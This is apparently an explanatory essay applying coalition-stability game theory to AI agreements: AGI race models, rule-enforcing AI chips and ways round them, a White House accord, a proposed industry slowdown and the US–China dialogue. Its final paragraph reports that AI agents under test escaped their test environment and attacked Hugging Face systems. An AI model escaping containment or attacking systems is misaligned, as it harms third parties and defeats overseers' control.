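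A lasting agreement has to specify in advance how the others will punish a group that leaves. The group can then choose its best reply to that punishment, so the punishment is sufficient only if it works against every reply. The agreement must therefore be in the beta-core, meaning that no group can secure a better payoff by leaving, even when it sees what the outsiders do.

In the three-party example, party 1 could get 0.5 alone if the other two made no effort. The efficient agreement gives it 0 without transfers, so it would leave even if the other two threatened to make no effort once it left. With a transfer of a little over 0.5, that threat would keep it in.

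Aumann's result makes punishment look easier than it usually is. He counts only the average payoff over an endless future, so one year's gain from cheating or loss from punishing does not matter. He also does not require that the punishers have a reason to carry out the threat once someone has left. But his test is also strict, because it lets a group commit to a joint plan for all future years. Under majority rule, two members of a committee of three can then take the whole prize every year, so under any division some pair could gain by leaving.

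Ali and Liu assume that parties who desert together can agree only on what to do now. Under this assumption, an equal division of the prize can last. As with the three roommates, deterring one member of each possible breakaway group is enough. If a group deserts, the others punish that member as though it had acted alone and leave the rest of the group unpunished. If the parties are patient and no two of them have exactly the same interests, deterring groups is no harder than deterring individuals.

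In one example, a buyer needs ten units, each worth $1 to the buyer, from two suppliers that can produce them at no cost. In a single round, the buyer can play the suppliers against each other and keep the whole $10. If the rounds repeat, the buyer can get $4 a round and each supplier $3, even if everyone values each round only two thirds as much as the one before.

Suppose the buyer could make a private deal with one supplier. If the deal gives the buyer at least $4, the buyer keeps everything in all later rounds. The supplier then gets at most $6 now and nothing later, which is worth an average of $2 a round, so the supplier refuses. If the deal gives the buyer less than $4, the others ignore it and the buyer loses money, so the buyer refuses.

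The plan fails if the others cannot see how the two divide the money. The buyer can secretly give the supplier the full $10 now and keep everything later. The supplier then averages $3.33 and the buyer $6.67, so both gain. An agreement that relies on repetition therefore needs to make both its members' conduct and the payments between them visible.

### When punishers change sides or renegotiate

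A group that leaves is harder to punish than a single party, partly because fewer parties remain to punish it. In the five-party game, if the others stop all effort, a party that leaves alone gets 0.5, but each member of a group of four still gets 8.

The remaining parties may also prefer to join the deserters. Suppose one party has cheated, and the other four are meant to act separately for a year, which would give them 4.5 each. One of them can instead make a deal with the cheat that gives both of them 5.

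States have faced this problem with economic sanctions. After Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the League of Nations asked its members to restrict trade with Italy. Austria, Hungary and Albania refused, and the sanctions did not cover oil. The League lifted them in 1936, after Italy had won.

Everyone may also want to cancel the punishment. During the year of separate action, each of the five gets 4.5 when they could all have 12.5. If they can meet and start again, they will be tempted to do so at once, and a party that expects to be forgiven has little reason not to cheat. Ali and Liu find that a threat to punish everyone equally usually fails their test, because the whole group would gain by abandoning it.

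A better punishment makes the cheat compensate the others. Suppose all five return to full effort, but for one year the cheat pays the others 2 each. The cheat gets 12.5 − 8 = 4.5, the same as if cooperation had collapsed. Each of the others gets 14.5, so they want to carry out the punishment. The cheat still needs a reason to pay, because if the other four would continue without it, it can refuse and collect 16.5 a year.

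*Coalitions and Recurrent Negotiation in Multilateral Relational Contracts* (Miller and Watson, 2025) studies a coalition that repeatedly renegotiates its own agreement while trying to influence outsiders. Because outsiders take no part in these negotiations, the members will drop any promise or threat to them that no longer suits the coalition at the next meeting. If the coalition renegotiates every year, it can reward outsiders for extra effort only by paying them before the next meeting. The less often it renegotiates, the more outsiders can rely on its longer-term promises.

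In one preliminary model of climate cooperation, the coalition pays outsiders to do more of the work. An outsider makes a greater effort than an otherwise identical member but gets a lower payoff. A country that hasn't signed can therefore be doing its part and still have a reason to join.

### Stable agreements that harm other people

Chander and Tulkens write that neither stability nor cooperation is desirable in itself, because people's welfare depends on what they get. The tests in this section count only the parties' payoffs. In Ali and Liu's example, repetition lets two suppliers keep charging a buyer who would otherwise make them compete, which would be a cartel if the suppliers were companies fixing prices.

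Cartels use many of the same devices as treaties. In the 1990s, producers of citric acid, a common food additive, secretly agreed on prices and sales quotas. They reported their sales to one another, and a firm that exceeded its quota had to buy from one that fell short of its quota. These purchases worked as side payments, and the reports made cheating visible.

Competition authorities try to make cartel agreements unstable. The United States and the European Union offer immunity from fines to the first cartel member to confess. This gives a firm a reason to leave on its own, even when no group of firms would gain by leaving together. A firm that suspects its partners are about to confess also has a reason to confess first.

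## What does the test for groups say about agreements on AI?

In September 2026, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the four companies that make them, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow the development of AI (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The companies' leaders had publicly supported a slower pace for safety. An agreement like this could fail because one company cheats or because several leave together, and competition law might prevent the companies from making it at all.

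### Two countries in a race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The first to build AGI gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers harms such as misuse, war and loss of control.

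When the other country keeps to the baseline, accelerating changes a country's expected payoff by

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c.

If this is positive, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is negative, there are two Nash equilibria, one in which both countries keep to the baseline and one in which both accelerate. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is one quarter:

| What the countries choose | Payoffs if c is 1 | Payoffs if c is 3 |
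|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 each | 6 each |
| One accelerates | 7 for that country, 3 for the other | 5 for that country, 1 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

With a cost of 1, each country does better by accelerating, no matter what the other does. With a cost of 3, neither wants to accelerate if it expects the other to hold back, and mutual restraint is also a strong Nash equilibrium because no other outcome gives either country more. But a two-country example can't show whether an agreement would survive a breakaway coalition, because a coalition of both countries leaves no one outside it.

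Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates once. In the version with a cost of 1, ignoring any profits made before AGI, a country that cheats gets 7 if AGI arrives in that round and 5 if it arrives later. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, cheating gives an average of 5.2, less than the 6 from keeping the agreement. If the chance is above one half, the average is more than 6 and cheating is better. The threat therefore deters cheating least when AGI is close. It also works only if each country can detect the other's cheating, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasise verification. They leave games with more than two actors to future work.

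### Many developers, but one defector at a time

The model in *Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) covers any number of developers, both states and private companies. Each repeatedly decides whether to cooperate, how much to spend on research and whether to share its results. Shared results go into a common pool, which grows faster when more developers contribute. Young's main theorem gives conditions under which everyone can cooperate and share at every step: shared knowledge grows fast enough, verification is cheap enough and punishment is severe enough.

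The theorem concerns a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, in which no single developer gains by changing its plan at any stage of the game. It does not test whether several developers could gain by changing their plans together. Young only sketches the proof, which relies on a folk theorem for games where everyone can see what the others did. But elsewhere in the same model, an audit catches a cheat only 80% of the time. The result is therefore better read as a conjecture about cheating by a single developer than as a proof that cooperation would last.

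Young also describes a possible consortium whose members share their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A member would lose access to the shared weights within 72 hours of verified cheating.

This penalty would probably deter a group less than it would deter a single member. Suppose five members contribute equally. One that leaves alone keeps only its own fifth of the new work. Four that leave together can keep sharing four fifths of it, and the member left behind bears most of the loss. Young suggests that full members should have at least 20% of the leading laboratories' computing capacity and reach 80% of the best performance on standard tests. Members this strong could also most easily continue without the others.

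### How likely must a defector be to win?

In *Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) study agreements that rely on special AI chips. In their proposal, a tamper-resistant processor attached to each chip could prove what the chip has done or stop it from breaking agreed rules. In an appendix, they examine when one of two states would secretly break such an agreement.

Let cooperation be worth 1 to each state and winning an AI race be worth W. Losing is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe that harms both sides. If r is the risk of catastrophe in a race and p is the first defector's chance of winning when no catastrophe occurs, defection pays when

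W × (1 − r) × p > 1.

Aarne and Petrie set the value of winning at 1.5 and the risk at 10%. Defection is then worthwhile only if the defector has more than a 74% chance of winning. They base the 10% partly on a 2023 survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie chose a higher number because the survey question did not assume an uncontrolled race. The value of winning is harder to justify. If it were 2 instead of 1.5, a 56% chance of winning would be enough.

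They also give a level of risk above which even a party certain to win would not defect, but their formula for it, 1/W, is wrong. Their own condition gives 1 − 1/W. For a prize of 1.5, the correct level is 33%, not 67%. For a prize of 3, the formula makes the agreement look too safe. It implies that a 40% risk would deter everyone, although a party certain to win could still expect 1.8 by defecting.

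Treating defeat as equal to catastrophe also makes defection look less attractive, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. If losing to a rival were worth 0.3, the threshold would fall from 74% to 68%.

Verification in this model mainly serves to lower p, the defector's chance of winning the race. If the other state discovers the violation quickly, it can start racing before the defector has much of a lead, which keeps p near one half. Chips that only report violations would leave both states with a lot of unrestricted computing power, so a race could begin suddenly. Chips that block violations would prevent this, but a state that found a way around the block would have a larger advantage while its rival's chips were still restricted.

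### When two of three parties leave together

The same condition can show how a group might break an agreement that no single party would leave. Suppose there are three parties, A, B and C, and each gets 1 by cooperating. The risk of catastrophe is still 10%. The other numbers are assumptions chosen for illustration, not estimates:

| Who leaves | Chance of winning | Prize for each winner | Expected payoff for each leaver |
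|---|---|---|---|
| One party | 50% | 1.5 | 0.68 |
| A and B together | 95% | 1.2 | 1.03 |

No party would leave alone, but A and B would leave together. Each would gain less because they have to share the prize. The value to each may fall by less than half, since a state that already has most of what it wants may care little about getting the rest.

The pair's gain is fragile and disappears if their chance of winning is below 93%, if the risk of catastrophe is above 12%, or if the prize is worth less than 1.17 to each. If the three parties were equally strong and C discovered the departure at once, the pair might have only a two-thirds chance of winning. Each would then expect 0.72 from leaving, so both would stay. The example is more plausible when A and B are both far ahead of C, or when they can hide their work for a long time.

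After leaving with B, A could learn from their joint work and then betray B by trying to win alone. A would gain from this only if its chance of winning alone were above 76%, assuming the risk stayed the same. If each had about half of the pair's 95% chance, neither would gain by betraying the other, so the breakaway would also count under the coalition-proof test. The breakaway would be less secure if one partner moved far ahead of the other.

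C has a strong reason to keep the other two in the agreement, because it expects only 0.07 if they leave. If payoffs are transferable, C can give each of them 0.03 and keep 0.94, and all three then do better than if the two left. But if every pair had a 95% chance of winning against the third party, no payments could keep all three together. The amounts that each pair could earn by leaving add up to 6.16, which is more than twice the total of 3 that the three parties earn by cooperating, so the core would be empty.

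### Who can change the rules on the chips?

Coalitions also matter to the design of the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the software enforcing the rules could expire unless a set of *approvers*, such as three major states, signed an extension. It is hard to decide how many signatures to require.

Changing how many of the three states must sign changes who can exploit the system, but doesn't prevent exploitation. If one signature is enough, a state can agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If two are needed, any two states can refuse to sign and make demands of the third. If all three must sign, any state can make such demands alone.

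Aarne and Petrie consider several remedies. Chips could report which version of the rules they were using, though a state might claim that some chips had been lost. Each approver's signing key could sit inside a device that cannot sign two conflicting versions. If the signatures expired, chips could return to basic rules, so a state that lost a vote could still use its chips for ordinary purposes. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

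The same problem arises in building the chips. Two rival blocs could each supply a security processor, and the chip would lock itself if the two processors disagreed. Each bloc would then need to trust only its own processor, but a country outside both blocs would have to trust them not to collude.

### Could a chip supplier or a state have a veto?

A supplier of advanced chips could prevent a breakaway if the group could not win without those chips. The supplier would not need to stop the group's work altogether, however. In the example, A and B would stay if a refusal to sell them chips cut their chance of winning from 95% to 90%, because each would then expect only 0.97.

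The supplier has a veto only if the group cannot buy elsewhere, has few chips in stock and cannot persuade the supplier to join it. Each condition is doubtful. Other companies make AI chips, including Huawei in China, and developers already own large numbers of them. A supplier would also lose revenue by refusing to sell to the group. The supplier may have more influence over how fast a group can expand than over what the group can do with its existing chips.

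A state can strengthen this veto by controlling exports. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips but has allowed some sales under licence, including Nvidia's H200, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Washington can therefore block some sales that Nvidia wants to make. It could use this power to enforce an agreement or to gain an advantage over a rival. A party that fears being put at a disadvantage may want its own chip industry before it signs anything, and that industry would weaken the veto.

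### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four commitments. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and give a board committee responsibility for oversight. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

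The accord is voluntary. It sets no penalties, names no auditors and puts no government agency in charge. It originally had no deadlines, but the companies and the White House agreed on some when they met on 3 December. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor by the end of 2026. By the end of January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their controls and aim to hold their first board reviews.

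*Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion article critical of the accord, argues that every signatory already had all four layers of control. If this is right, the accord probably passes the solo test, because companies give up little by keeping it and could face bad publicity or stricter laws if they left. A group would gain little more by leaving than a single company would, since no company needs a partner to dismiss its auditor. Companies might still prefer to leave together to share the blame.

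The incentives would change if an auditor's report could delay a valuable product. One company might then look for a more lenient auditor. Several could agree to use the same lenient one, so that none of them looked worse than the others. All six could also agree to weaken the standards, since they write them. The people most likely to suffer from this are not parties to the accord, so neither Nash equilibrium nor the core counts their losses.

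Many other companies train or use advanced models. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that the accord is worded as if it were made on behalf of all of them, though only six signed. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its commitments into law, and a bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, contains many of the same principles. A law could bind companies that never signed and prevent the six from abandoning their commitments at will. *Incumbent Advantage* objects that smaller companies and developers who publish their models' weights would have to build controls that the six already have.

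### A coordinated slowdown

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more demanding arrangement on 12 September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for AI companies to slow down until safety research could catch up. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, the first of his three steps would place independent evaluators inside each company with access similar to an employee's. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) supported his call the same day, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to the lawsuit.

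Public support for a slowdown still leaves the pace to be agreed. If the companies did agree on one, each might gain by secretly exceeding it. Huamani reports that senior employees of several leading laboratories described this problem in a July statement. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort instead.

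A group could do more damage than a single cheat if it pooled computing power or divided up research. Evaluators in separate companies might miss such a joint project because each would see only part of it. They would be more likely to find it if they could compare training plans and the movement of staff, chips and money between companies.

But training plans and release dates are sensitive information for competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that American competition authorities issued guidance in 2014 on sharing information about cyberattacks. The guidance covers technical information, such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, not companies' output or strategic plans, so it may not protect an agreement about the pace of development. An independent body might solve this by collecting the plans and telling the companies only whether each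 had kept its promise.

Competition law also limits the side payments that could keep parties in a slowdown agreement. Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat such an agreement as a restriction on output or innovation under the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. Paying a competitor to go slower would probably increase that risk. In a 2013 case, *FTC v. Actavis*, the US Supreme Court ruled that a drug company can violate competition law by paying a rival to delay a cheaper version of its product. So C's payments to A and B in the earlier example might be possible between states but illegal between companies. A government could instead provide the money, for example by paying for safety research at companies that kept to the agreed pace.

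An agreement among all the companies to slow down could carry a greater legal risk than a research partnership between two of them that wanted to break it and go faster. An existing statute gives joint research projects partial protection from competition claims, though it does not make every such project legal.

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. By early October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, called the request "moat-digging" because he suspected the companies of trying to keep out competitors. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice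 Department's antitrust division, thought existing law was sufficient but offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection.

If the companies will not proceed without an exemption, the government has something close to a veto. It could set conditions, such as publishing records of the companies' meetings. Publishing them might also make the agreement more stable, since private messages undermined cooperation in the Berlin experiment.

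### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House expected it to meet by November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Scott Bessent, before he travelled to China that month, said the two governments wanted to avoid misunderstandings, share methods for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents.

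Bessent later said Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this promise. Trump also said at the time that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

With only two parties, the main question is whether either would gain by breaking its promise alone, and the answer probably differs between the four aims. A state may gain by reporting an accident if the warning prevents a war, but lose if the report reveals a weakness. The promise about human control is harder to keep, because a military that lets machines decide may act faster than its opponent. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research organisation, told VOA that China's military has sought this kind of speed. Each side would also find it hard to check whether a person or a machine made a decision inside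 the other's command centres.

Groups would matter more if the dialogue led to limits on developing AI. Other states could continue the work, and companies might move their work there. A country with few developers could attract them with electricity, data centres or weaker rules. The two governments could discourage this by controlling access to chips and to their markets. But they could also become a breakaway coalition by leaving a broader international agreement and setting terms that suited only the two of them.

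### One cheat, several, or no agreement at all

It makes sense to worry first about a single defector, because one party can break an agreement without persuading anyone else or risking that a partner exposes the plan. A party with a large lead may not need a partner. If winning is worth 1.5 and a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, a state with an 80% chance of winning expects 1.08 from racing, so it would not join an agreement worth 1. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker state could offer concessions to persuade it to join. Without concessions, the stronger state would join only if it believed the risk of catastrophe was above 17%.

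The argument for checking groups is strongest when several parties are close in capability and two of them together could outcompete the rest. But partners who break away must also agree on who controls the resulting system. This may be harder than dividing the savings from a water plant, because the system could give one partner power over the other. No strict agreement on the pace of AI development exists yet, so we can't observe whether one party leaving alone or a group leaving together is the greater danger in practice.

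Others think the companies do not need to coordinate. The subscribers who sued do not object to each company deciding for itself to slow down. They argue that a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable and leave safety to private agreements between powerful companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said AI companies can make safe products without coordinating, and that the law already allows legitimate cooperation on safety.

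This disagreement depends partly on who bears the harm when something goes wrong. If a company has to pay for all the harm its models cause, it has a good reason to slow down on its own when they are dangerous. But in the model by Abraham and colleagues, a country that holds back suffers the same harm as the one that accelerates, so holding back alone does not protect it.

Each description fits some of the risks. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei cited the incident as evidence that existing safeguards were inadequate. A court could in principle make a company pay for damage like this, because the victim and the source are known, but not for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth or left no working court.
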